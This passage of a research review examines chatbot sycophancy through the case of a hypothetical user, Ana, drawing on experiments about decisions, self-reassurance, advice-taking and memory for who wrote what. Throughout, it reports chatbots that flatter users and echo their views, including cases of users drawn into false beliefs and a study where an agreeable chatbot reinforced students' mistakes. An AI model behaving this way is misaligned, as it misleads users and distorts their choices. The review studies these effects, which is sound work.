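The remaining risk is small for a mathematical reason. If a user starts out 50% sure of a claim, reasons perfectly and has the right expectations about how much chatbots vary, then averaged over those chatbots, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in no more than about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases can be slight, but they quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

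Real users can do much worse than this ideal. The paper mentions two men whose long conversations with chatbots convinced them of things that weren't true. Eugene Torres believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic but carried on. It would take experiments with people to find out whether a warning can make an ordinary user anything like the informed one.

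The simulated users also get all their information from the chatbot. Ana can phone her sister, and the call would probably teach her more than another 99 chatbot replies.

### Advice that brought people closer together

If a chatbot were a pure echo, people who started with opposite leanings should end up further apart, or at least no closer. The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested this. Each participant faced ten of the 30 decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was either the ordinary one or the more sycophantic version, which was instructed to make them feel confident.

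Despite the ordinary chatbot's slant, people who leaned in opposite directions moved towards each other. Without a chat, their choices were about one standard deviation apart. After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and both sides had moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in ten of the 30 decisions and widened in one. Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

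With the more sycophantic chatbot, the narrowing disappeared, and people's choices were about as far apart as if they had never talked to it. So sycophancy did affect people's decisions, but the chatbot also gave them something that counteracted that effect.

A model in the paper's appendix describes what that might be. The chatbot has some information about the best choice, the same for everyone, and it shifts its advice towards each user's leaning. In an invented example, two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One leans towards $70 and the other towards $30, while the chatbot's information points to $50. Both take the advice at face value and settle halfway between it and their own leaning.

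| Shift towards the user | Advice to each person | Final choices | Gap (at first $40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 and $50 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
| $10 | $60 and $40 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $20 | $70 and $30 | $70 and $30 | $40 |
| $30 | $80 and $20 | $75 and $25 | $50 |

A shift of $20 makes the chatbot a pure echo, because each person hears their own number back. Their choices don't change, though they may well feel surer of them. With a smaller shift, the advice is still slanted, but it is less extreme than the person hearing it, so the two people move closer together.

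In the paper's model, users can also subtract the slant they expect. If $\beta$ is the actual shift, $\hat{\beta}$ the shift that users expect, $\Delta\mu$ the gap between their leanings and $w$ the weight they put on advice, then

$$\text{change in the gap} = w\left[2(\beta - \hat{\beta}) - \Delta\mu\right].$$

Users who predict the shift exactly end up at $60 and $40 in every row of the table, as they would with an impartial chatbot. The paper's preferred explanation is that people know from experience roughly how agreeable chatbots are and allow for it, so only unexpected sycophancy distorts their choices.

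That would be good news for Ana, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The second row shows that people who don't correct for the slant at all also move closer together, as long as the slant is modest. The paper reports that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than others, which fits the idea that they have learned to correct for the slant. However, these users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have converged more because they benefited more from them. Participants weren't asked how much slant they expected.

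The result conflicts less with the number-rule experiment than it first appears to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares a chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compare a chatbot with an unbiased source of examples. Someone in the second row of the table ends up closer to $50 than they would have without advice, but further from it than they would have with impartial advice. The tasks also differed in how much a chatbot could contribute. On a tax bill or an investment, it can offer facts and arguments. In the number game, it contributed only the next sequence, which the default chatbot seems to have based on the participant's guess.

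In the experiment, the opening message described the decision, and there was no absent person with another side to tell, as there is in Ana's case. According to the paper, sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to people's identity, possibly including conflicts between people. Even if Ana has learned to discount the usual amount of flattery, that won't correct for what she left out. But she knows that her sister had already moved the dinner, so she can make that correction more easily than the chatbot can, if she thinks of it.

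## Do people discount their own reassurance?

To correct for what she left out, Ana would have to be a little suspicious of her own account. The claim about chatbots assumes that she already is, and that comfort counts for less with her when she knows it is her own. Research on advice has repeatedly found the opposite, that people favour their own opinions over other people's. The assumption is still plausible, since people often tell themselves that everything will be fine without quite believing it. If both tendencies are real, they must apply to different people or to different kinds of statement.

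### Good news from oneself

The closest support for the assumption comes from four studies of psychology students by Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs (2003), in *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes*. They predicted that students with low self-esteem would be reluctant to accept good news from themselves. They suggested that such people may fear seeming boastful, may pay such close attention to other people's opinions that they hardly notice their own impressions, or may not regard themselves as a credible source of praise.

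In one study, researchers chose 144 students from the top and bottom quarters on a self-esteem questionnaire. The students were told that improvement over a series of anagrams was the best sign of ability, and then each solved 15 on a computer. About half got the hardest anagrams first and the easiest last, so they would feel themselves getting faster. The rest got the same anagrams in random order. An experimenter then looked at each student's results and either praised the last few answers or made a neutral remark. Later, students rated how much they had improved on a scale from 1 to 9.

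| Average rating of own improvement | No good news | Felt improvement only | Praise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | 5.3 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| High self-esteem | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

Without praise, the feeling of getting faster raised the ratings of confident students by almost two points and hardly affected those of the other students. Praise alone raised both groups' ratings by more than two points.

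The groups differed significantly in their response to felt improvement, but not in their response to praise. The three-way interaction, which tests whether the groups' different responses to felt improvement also depended on what the experimenter said, was not significant (p = 0.24). Josephs and colleagues don't consider this a problem, which seems fair, because their prediction concerns each source of good news separately.

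More importantly, the anagrams really did get easier, and students in a pilot study noticed this as well as their own increasing speed. A student who sped up but reported no improvement may therefore have drawn the right conclusion. The experimenter also praised the students out loud, while their increasing speed was only a hint that they had to interpret. Noticing that one is getting faster at anagrams isn't much like telling oneself "I did nothing wrong".

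In a follow-up, 91 students each received good news from only one of the two sources. Those with low self-esteem reported more improvement after praise than after feeling themselves speed up (averages of 6.8 and 5.7), while the source made no difference for those with high self-esteem. The students also rated how they felt about themselves at that moment, on a scale from 16 to 80. Ratings were higher after praise than after felt improvement, by about five points in the low self-esteem group and two in the high self-esteem group. Only the five-point gap was significant by itself, but the two gaps did not differ significantly from each other. So it isn't clear that even people with high self-esteem feel as good about themselves after noticing their own improvement as they do after praise.

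Josephs and colleagues then tested how 81 students with low self-esteem responded to bad news. Some got anagrams that became harder, and others heard the experimenter remark that they seemed to have had trouble near the end. Feeling themselves slow down lowered their ratings by about 2.4 points, and the remark lowered them by about 1.6. So these students didn't ignore their own impressions in general. If Ana is like them, she may readily believe her own guilt and doubt only the comfort she gives herself. The study included no confident students, who might have reacted the same way.

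The remaining study is closest to Ana's situation because it involved comfort in words. Seventy-four students imagined two unpleasant events and rated how far they would believe the reassurance that followed. In one scenario, someone they had a crush on turned them down. They then imagined either looking in a mirror and telling themselves "It's okay, I know I'm attractive anyway", or meeting an attractive stranger who flirted with them and called them very good-looking. In the other scenario, classmates treated them badly during group work, and either they told themselves they weren't at fault or their friends told them so.

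On a scale from 1 to 7, the students with low self-esteem rated reassurance from themselves 3.8 on average and reassurance from others 5.0. Those with high self-esteem rated them 5.3 and 5.5, which was not a significant difference. This strong interaction between self-esteem and source (p < 0.001) is the best evidence that the discount exists.

But the two kinds of reassurance differed in more than their source. A stranger's flirting is much stronger evidence that someone is attractive than a look in the mirror. In the scenario, the students also talked to their reflection "to make yourself feel better", so the motive was explicit. Josephs and colleagues point out that after a rejection it may be more rational to believe an outsider. Self-reassurance is suspect on both grounds for discounting agreement, since it adds no information and the speaker wants it to be true.

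Both groups of students also rated it very likely that their friends would say they weren't at fault, with averages of 6.1 and 6.4 out of 7. If friends would say so whatever had happened, Bayes' rule gives their comfort almost no weight. The published scores average belief over several questions, so they don't show whether the students believed their friends anyway, or whether people who discount their own predictable comfort also discount predictable comfort from others.

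All four studies left out the middle half of the students. The "low" groups weren't especially low, averaging 2.8 and 2.9 on five-point scales in two of the studies. Josephs and colleagues suspect the discount might be larger in people who strongly dislike themselves.

### Kind sentences and credible sources

People with low self-esteem may feel worse after praising themselves, perhaps because they distrust the praise. In two experiments in *Positive self-statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009), some participants repeated the sentence "I'm a lovable person" or thought about how it was true. Those with low self-esteem felt worse afterwards than others with low self-esteem who hadn't repeated it, or who had thought about how it was both true and untrue. Participants with high self-esteem felt slightly better.

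National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking* gives a possible explanation. Someone who says something far more flattering than they can believe may dismiss it at once and be reminded of how far short they fall. This explanation depends on the gap between the sentence and the person's view of themselves, so it would apply just as well if a chatbot produced the sentence. The experimenters had also written the sentence, so participants weren't generating their own reassurance in the way Ana would.

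The finding may not be reliable in any case. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, ran two studies with about 225 and 237 participants. In one, they found no difference in mood or in how people felt about themselves between those who repeated a positive statement and those who didn't, whatever their usual self-esteem. In the other, they compared positive statements with writing about personal values and again found no difference. That result could mean that both exercises had the same effect, but the simpler study tested the original claim directly. The experiments on kind sentences therefore add little to the case for a discount.

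Self-verification is people's preference for feedback that matches their existing view of themselves, even when that view is unflattering. This could leave an insecure user unmoved by a chatbot's praise. *Says Who?* reports two preregistered studies with 342 adults, who received feedback attributed to either a student or an experienced psychologist. People preferred feedback that matched their self-view only when it was attributed to the student. When it was attributed to the psychologist, the preference disappeared in one study and reversed in the other. In one of the studies, the results also depended on how much authority people gave themselves and psychologists as judges.

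This fits the credibility explanation for the anagram results. People with low self-esteem may reject their own praise because they don't consider themselves good judges, but accept the same praise from someone who seems to be a good judge. The psychologist and the student were both human but differed in expertise, and a chatbot can seem expert without seeming human. If Ana trusts the reply because it sounds knowledgeable, a flat, clinical tone might overcome her self-doubt as easily as a warm one.

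### The usual preference for one's own opinion

For most other kinds of judgement, the evidence goes against the assumption. In a typical experiment on advice, a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and may then revise their own. If $i$ is the initial estimate, $a$ the advice and $f$ the final answer, the weight of advice is

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{|f-i|}{|a-i|}.$$

If someone guesses that life expectancy in Brazil is 60, sees another person's guess of 80 and settles on 65, they have moved a quarter of the way toward the other person's guess, giving it a weight of 0.25. Averaging the two guesses would give it a weight of 0.5.

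According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), people typically move only 20% to 30% of the way toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023), which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people, found that people moved 37% of the way when they knew nothing about the quality of the advice, 32% when it seemed poor and 48% when it seemed good. These averages combine different strategies. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, used data from 49 studies and found that people most often compromised, frequently kept their own answer, and seldom adopted the advice completely.

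This may be reasonable, because people know why they gave their own answer but not why the other person gave theirs. Trouche and colleagues tested this explanation by asking American participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each question again, with a reminder of their answer and an answer from another participant. On one or two questions, the researchers secretly switched the labels, so that the participant's earlier estimate appeared as the other person's and a number they had never given for that country appeared as their own.

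The table covers only the people who didn't report noticing the switch (between 68% and 84% of each sample). The last two columns show how far they moved towards the answer they believed was someone else's.

| Number falsely labelled as the participant's | Unaware participants | Weight on ordinary questions | Weight on switched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
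| Their estimate for a different country | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with both numbers lowered by one | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The same, answering as fast as possible | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In every version, people stayed closer to the number they believed was theirs than to the one they had actually given. Any reasons they remembered should have favoured their real answer, so the belief that the false one was theirs must have been enough to give it extra weight. People also did this under time pressure, when they had little chance to invent reasons for a number they had never chosen. If Ana treats comforting thoughts the way these participants treated estimates of life expectancy, learning that a thought was her own would make it more convincing.

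The switched questions still influenced people somewhat more than the ordinary ones, and the difference was significant in every version except the fast one. Trouche and colleagues suspect that repetition contributed, because people tend to find a statement truer when they have met it before. In the version with an arbitrary number, which produced the highest weight, the only number participants had already seen was their real estimate. A chatbot that repeats Ana's own phrases could persuade her in the same way, because the phrases are familiar, whether or not she knows where they came from.

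*Effects of judges' forecasting on their later combination of forecasts* (Harvey and Harries, 2004) reports an earlier experiment that varied a forecast's source and its label separately. Participants combined forecasts from four advisers. One of these was either their own earlier forecast or someone else's, labelled truthfully or falsely. As Trouche and colleagues describe the result, people gave this forecast less weight only when it both came from someone else and was labelled as someone else's, so they gave their own forecast equal weight under either label.

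Estimating numbers about other countries is very different from reassuring oneself about guilt, but the same preference appears with political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) showed people altered versions of their own survey answers. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to explain the answers presented as their own. They were apparently persuaded by arguments they had just made up, which is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of one's own reasoning.

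The three experiments in *Where Did This Thought Come From?* are closer still to the comparison the claim needs, because the researchers changed only where participants' own thoughts seemed to come from. Participants listed positive or negative thoughts about topics such as diets and plastic surgery, and were then led to see them as coming either from themselves or from an outside source. They based their attitudes more on the thoughts that seemed to be their own, apparently because they liked those thoughts better. The pattern reversed when the researchers made the outside source seem valid and the inner one seem unreliable. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on which source people have more confidence in, which is usually themselves.

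Most of the research on advice concerns disagreement, whereas Ana's chatbot agrees with what she hopes is true. The weight of advice can't be calculated when the advice equals the initial estimate, because its denominator is the difference between the two. Trouche and colleagues had to drop 16 answers for this reason. Agreement might make a person more confident in an estimate without changing it, and this measure wouldn't detect that.

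### Arguments under another person's name

Reassurance usually comes with reasons, which people might examine differently from numbers. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked them to justify each answer. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their answers. On one problem, the other person's argument was really the participant's own, and the reminder showed an answer the participant had not given.

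The researchers excluded about half of the participants, who said afterwards that they had noticed the argument was their own. Among the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes before. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they weren't just being stubborn.

The experimenters repeated this with 174 people, first asking for a quick, intuitive answer. When participants then had to write down their reasons, most kept that answer, and they were about as likely to keep a wrong one as a right one. The experimenters later presented participants' own arguments as someone else's. Those who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument 58% of the time, and they again rejected bad arguments more often (69%) than good ones (43%).

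This is nearly the opposite of what the claim about Ana requires. People were easy on arguments they knew were their own, and stricter when the origin was hidden. But the disguised argument always opposed the answer participants believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues note that when people already agree with a conclusion, they tend to examine the argument superficially, whoever made it. A reply about how exhausted guests can spoil a dinner supports what Ana would like to conclude, so she may go easy on it, and would have gone equally easy on it if she had thought of it herself.

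### Talking to oneself as Sigmund Freud

Two virtual-reality experiments tested something closer to personal comfort. *Conversations between self and self as Sigmund Freud* (Osimo, Pizarro and colleagues, 2015) describes the smaller one, in which men at a university in Barcelona counselled themselves about a mild personal problem. Each man wore a headset and a motion-capture suit, and saw a virtual body that looked like his own and moved with him. He described his problem to a virtual counsellor across the room. Then he switched into the counsellor's body, watched a replay of himself explaining the problem, and gave advice. After switching back, he saw and heard the counsellor give him that advice. He could go back and forth for as long as he liked.

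Twelve men did this twice, a week apart, with a different problem each time. One week the counsellor looked like Freud, and the software lowered the man's voice by two semitones. The other week the counsellor was a second copy of the man himself. Mood improved with both counsellors, but more with Freud. With only 12 men, the estimated extra improvement on a standard mood questionnaire ranged from 0.1 to 8 points, so the effect was just distinguishable from zero. Ratings of happiness also rose more with Freud.

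Ten other men were counsellors in a Freud body that didn't follow their movements, which weakened the feeling that the body was theirs. Their happiness rose less than that of the men whose Freud body moved with them. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the mood questionnaire.

The men's own advice seems to have helped them more when someone else appeared to give it, which at first sight is what the claim predicts. But they had spoken that advice moments earlier, so they can hardly have forgotten whose it was. If the effect is real, a different face can make people's own words more helpful without confusing them about the source. Human-like framing might work on Ana in the same way, and reminding her that the reply reflected her account would then change little.

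The men may also have given better advice as Freud. One of them complained that his boss spoke to him rudely. As Freud, he first suggested talking to the boss. After replying as himself that he had tried that, he raised the possibility, as Freud, that he had done something to upset the boss. Osimo and colleagues remark that he probably knew this already, but he said it only when he was in Freud's body. Ana's message leaves out this kind of unflattering thought. The man's mood may have improved because he had found a more honest way to see the problem.

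Osimo and colleagues argue that seeing oneself from outside can't be the whole explanation, since the men did that with both counsellors. Freud's reputation, which the researchers reinforced with a large picture of him on the laboratory wall, could still explain the result, as could any change in how a person thinks when speaking as a famous therapist. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to record a man's advice once and play the same recording from both bodies.

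*An experimental study of a virtual reality counselling paradigm using embodied self-dialogue* (Slater, Neyret and colleagues, 2019) reports the larger experiment, which compared self-counselling with talking to a scripted virtual Freud. Of 58 people, 29 switched between their own virtual body and Freud's, advising themselves as Freud. The other 29 stayed in their own body, and Freud replied with prepared questions and comments. A week later, 86% of the self-counselling group said they were doing, feeling or thinking something differently, compared with 48% of the scripted group. Both groups were less bothered by the problem they had discussed, with no clear difference between them.

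People who knew that Freud's words were their own reported more benefit than people who heard words from elsewhere. This counts against the idea that self-generated advice loses its force once its origin is known, but the groups also differed in other ways. A script prepared in advance could hardly be specific to each person's problem, whereas people who advised themselves knew their problem in detail. They also practised looking at it as an outsider. When Slater and colleagues asked what had helped, people in this group often mentioned seeing themselves from outside or finding their own answers. In earlier work that Slater and colleagues describe, people reasoned more wisely about a partner's infidelity when they imagined it happening to a friend. An outside perspective could therefore explain much of the benefit, without any change in how people judge the source.

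Some designers want to build chatbots that are openly copies of their users. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) presents them as a way to support mental health and draws on research suggesting that positive self-talk can build motivation and resilience. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes them as "digital mirrors" and discusses variants such as a clone of the user's younger self. These proposals would make little sense if people always dismissed comfort they knew to be their own. Researchers could also use such a chatbot to make the missing comparison, by having it and an ordinary chatbot give people the same reassuring sentence.

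### Which users could have a discount to lose

Some evidence suggests that people who think poorly of themselves discount favourable statements about their own worth or conduct when they are the source. But people generally give extra weight to estimates, attitudes and arguments they believe are their own. Confident people seem to accept reassurance from themselves about as readily as from others, at least when they imagine receiving it.

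For someone like Ana, it isn't obvious which opinion is her own. She feels guilty, but she also tells herself that she needed a quiet night. If the guilt is what she really believes, she may resist the comforting thought because it conflicts with that belief, as people resist advice that conflicts with their opinions, and not because the thought came from her. This can't easily explain the results of Josephs and colleagues, though. Praise from an experimenter should have clashed just as much with the students' low opinion of themselves, yet they accepted it. The source does seem to matter to such people, but unmatched wording makes it hard to tell how much.

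The claim could therefore apply to Ana if she has little faith in her own judgement and wants to hear that she isn't a bad sister. She could then accept a sentence from a chatbot that seems to be a credible outsider, even if she wouldn't accept it from herself. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites a study suggesting that people with lower self-esteem are more likely to overvalue validation from AI. That is consistent with the claim, but it would also be true if these people respond strongly to outside praise and know that the chatbot has heard only their side.

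If Ana is confident, she discounts her own reassurance little or not at all, so forgetting that it came from her would make little or no difference to how much she trusts it. The chatbot may still make her more confident in other ways.

This limits how large an effect experiments are likely to find. As a rough illustration, suppose human-like framing closed the whole 1.2-point gap that Josephs and colleagues found between reassurance from oneself and from others, but only for the quarter of users with the lowest self-esteem. Average belief across all users would rise by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Researchers who didn't measure self-esteem could easily miss this, or find a small average effect and wrongly attribute it to everyone.

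## How people keep track of whose idea it was

Ana may distrust her own comforting thoughts, but she first has to recognise them as hers. A week later, she has to rely on memory to recognise them unless she reopens the chat.

### How people work out where a memory came from

In the standard account, set out by Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) in *Source Monitoring*, people infer where a memory came from. An encyclopedia article by Johnson and Mitchell, also called *Source Monitoring*, explains how the inference works.

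A person's memory of an event includes some of what they saw, heard, felt and thought, and where and when it happened. When they remember the event, some of these details come back, and they compare them with what they expect from different kinds of memory. Memories of things they saw or read usually have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of things they thought up have more traces of mental effort, such as searching for a reason. A memory with many traces of effort and no sensory detail will therefore seem like their own thought.

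People usually make this judgement quickly and without deliberating, but they may check more carefully when a mistake would be costly. In one of Johnson and Mitchell's examples, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but then recalls that Frank was out of town at the time. Ana could check in a similar way by recalling that she typed the words "exhausting week" before the chatbot replied.

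People misjudge where a memory came from because different sources can leave similar memories. Some dreams are more vivid than some real events, and people confuse two sources more often when they heard similar things from each. The features that distinguish sources are also weaker in memory when people are distracted or attend to their own feelings instead of the details of the event. Ana was upset that evening, so she may remember her relief better than who made which points.

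People also remember hearing things they only inferred. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, they often remember hearing that he broke it. Ana's chatbot told her that her choice was understandable. If she concluded from this that her sister had overreacted, she might later remember the chatbot saying so. She would then be mistaking her own conclusion for the chatbot's opinion.

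When people can't remember where an idea came from, they may choose whichever source seems most plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. By the same reasoning, Ana might attribute a polished sentence about self-care to the chatbot, because it probably sounds more like the chatbot than like her on a bad evening.

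### Ana's point in the chatbot's words

Ana wrote that she had needed one quiet night, and the chatbot replied that looking after herself didn't make her a bad sister. The reply made much the same point as Ana's message, in smoother prose and under the chatbot's name. She put no effort into composing the sentence, so her memory of it has few of the traces that mark a thought as her own and has the features of something she read. The framework therefore predicts that she will remember the sentence as the chatbot's.

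Ana would be right that the chatbot wrote the sentence, but she also has to remember that it did so because of what she had told it. She can forget this connection between the two memories and still remember exactly who wrote what. She would then count her own view and the chatbot's echo of it as two opinions. Experiments on source memory usually test only whether people remember who produced something, which is easier to remember than the connection.

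The framework also gives no obvious reason to expect human-like framing to worsen Ana's memory. In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, perceptual similarity was one of three conditions that affected how often people mistook other people's answers for their own. If similar sources are the hardest to tell apart, a chatbot with a name and a distinct personality should be easier for Ana to separate from her own thoughts than a plain text box that repeats her phrases. Human-like framing might still affect her judgement, rather than her memory, by making her less likely to think about why the chatbot agreed with her.

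### Taking ideas and giving them away

People generally remember things they produced themselves better than things they heard or read, which psychologists call the generation effect. This should help Ana remember her own side of the conversation, but it doesn't prevent mistakes about who said what.

The best-studied error is unintended plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which people mistake someone else's idea for their own. In the standard experiment, which Brown and Murphy introduced in 1989, members of a group take turns suggesting answers and later try to recall only their own. They usually include a few of other people's. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, but the task also differed, so the computer may not have been the reason.

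For the claim about Ana to hold, she must make the opposite mistake and credit the chatbot with a thought that was hers. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that the standard experiment can't detect this mistake because it never asks people to recall their partner's ideas. They had 40 people work in pairs, taking turns to name things in categories such as fruit and furniture. A day later and again after a week, half the participants tried to recall their own answers and half tried to recall their partner's. On both occasions, the share of recalled answers that came from the wrong person was about twice as high among those recalling their partner's answers as among those recalling their own.

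That makes giving ideas away look more common than taking them, but people also remembered more of their own answers, so they had more of them to misattribute. In a follow-up, the researchers therefore looked only at the answers people recalled. They asked 19 people to write everything they could remember in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a day, people put 6% of their own answers and 9% of their partner's in the wrong column. After a week, the figures were 17% and 22%, and the difference between the two kinds of mistake was not significant. So people do give their own ideas away, more often as time passes, but they seem about as likely to take someone else's.

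The tendency to credit someone else is clearer for things nobody said. When people falsely recognise a new item, they more often attribute it to the other person than to themselves, which researchers call the "it-had-to-be-you" effect. If an item feels familiar but people don't remember any effort in producing it, it seems unlikely to be their own. This would apply to Ana if she remembered the chatbot saying that her sister had overreacted when neither she nor the chatbot had said so.

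Putting effort into someone else's idea can also make it feel like one's own. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, by Perfect and Stark (2012), groups of four thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. They then imagined some of the group's ideas and wrote three improvements to each of several others. A week later, they tried to recall only their own ideas. On average, each person also listed 0.3 of the other members' ideas that they hadn't returned to, 0.5 of those they had imagined and 1.4 of those they had improved. The last figure was the same whether they had improved the ideas for their own use or for an older adult, so personal relevance can't explain the increase. Perfect and Stark think improving an idea leaves much the same traces of effort as coming up with it.

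If Ana took the chatbot's point about exhausted guests and developed it in her next message, she might later remember the point as her own. When a chatbot mirrors her, however, it develops her thought, and she doesn't make the effort of putting it into words.

### Who had the idea, a week later

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements with 184 adults in the US and the UK. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. For each problem, they entered five ideas, each one to three keywords long, and later in the session wrote a sentence explaining each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they had to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, and could only paste in its text and delete parts of it. For the rest, they had no access to the chatbot.

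About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", answered the same question about the sentence, and rated their confidence in each answer. The table gives the researchers' estimates.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
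|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The 37.7% is the most striking result, but it concerns people taking the chatbot's ideas for their own, whereas the claim is about the reverse. Participants made this mistake 62% of the time when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, much as people did after improving other people's ideas. If Ana discounts her own reassurance, the mistake would make the chatbot's point less comforting to her. If she favours her own opinions, as people did when researchers switched the labels on their estimates, it would make the point more convincing because she thought it was hers, not because she took it for an outside opinion.

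The second row is closer to her situation. Participants credited the AI with a part in their own idea 36% of the time when the chatbot had worded it, compared with 8% when they had written the sentence themselves. The question may explain some of this, since a person who had an idea and then used the chatbot to develop it could reasonably answer that they had AI support.

The four results also suggest that people partly inferred whose idea it was from the style of the sentence. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's, a gap of 30 points. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% of their own and 21% of the chatbot's, a gap of 43 points. The chatbot's wording made them less willing to claim any idea, but didn't make them worse at telling their own ideas from the chatbot's. The test showed only the sentences, not the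 original keywords, and 58% of participants said that features such as tone, grammar or British spelling could help them decide. So the chatbot's wording may have misled people about whose idea it was without erasing their memory of having had it.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimated that, among solutions people recognised, people remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences. If Ana remembers only the gist, that tired people need a rest, she may assume she thought of it, but if she remembers a neat sentence, she may credit the chatbot with the whole thought.

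A user who misremembers whose idea it was probably wouldn't doubt her memory enough to check. When participants had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, they were no more confident in their right answers about whose idea it was than in their wrong ones. Across the whole test, they also overestimated how many ideas they had attributed correctly.

The researchers chose problems that wouldn't stir up emotions, and the chatbot didn't tell anyone that they had behaved well. Ana might be better than these participants at remembering which ideas were hers, because she lived through the week that tired her, whereas they came up with ideas about topics like ocean plastic for a paid task. She might also be worse at it, since she was attending to her feelings. The experiment can't show whether human-like framing matters, because everyone used the same plain chatbot.

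### Not noticing, forgetting and not applying

Ana might not notice that the chatbot's reply depended on what she told it, or she might realize it that evening and forget within a week. She might also remember it but not consider it when deciding how much weight to give the reply.

Experiments on source memory can usually show only whether people forget who produced what. They provide little evidence about whether people notice that a chatbot's reply depends on what they told it. In the study by Zindulka and colleagues, for example, participants knew at each step whether they were using the chatbot. These experiments also don't measure how much weight people give an idea once they have named its source. An interface that records who wrote what could therefore correct Ana's memory without changing how much comfort she takes from the reply.

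People can also remember where an idea came from but not use that information. Hollins and colleagues note that a demanding memory task can lead people to neglect the source, but that this was unlikely in their two-column test, which required a source for every answer. Ana has no such requirement in ordinary life. When her sister rings, she may think "it was understandable" without asking herself who said so, or why.

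### What users notice

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot supported students' mistaken beliefs about the problem, and the other corrected them. The researchers kept the chatbots otherwise as similar as possible, including in friendliness. With the agreeable chatbot, students spent more time following unhelpful advice and repaired the programs less successfully.

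In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Twelve had noticed none, five mentioned differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and only seven described something related to it, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but said the correcting one gave them more alternative ideas, so they noticed one effect of the agreement even though most didn't identify it as the cause.

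Several students put the differences down to their own questions. One thought the agreeable chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another thought they had done worse with it because their questions were uninformed. Students asked the two chatbots similar proportions of questions based on misconceptions, so the way they asked can't explain much of the difference. These students missed the sycophancy and blamed their prompting for the lack of criticism, but they did realise that what they received depended on what they typed. The claim about Ana is about this mirroring, which users can notice even when they miss the sycophancy.

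Other users look for mirroring deliberately. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users recognised sycophancy by its flattery, such as praise for an ordinary question. Some tested for it by pretending to be a different person or comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots. One proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and ChatGPT supported the ideas anyway.

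Some commenters also understood that their wording shaped the reply. One explained that if you mention feeling unwell and then ask whether bananas are an allergen, the answer leans towards allergy, while a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gets a more balanced answer. Another said AI is good at mirroring a user's tone and reinforcing their viewpoint, and thought users were partly responsible for the agreement they received. These commenters had learned from experience much of what Dubois and colleagues found by rewriting prompts.

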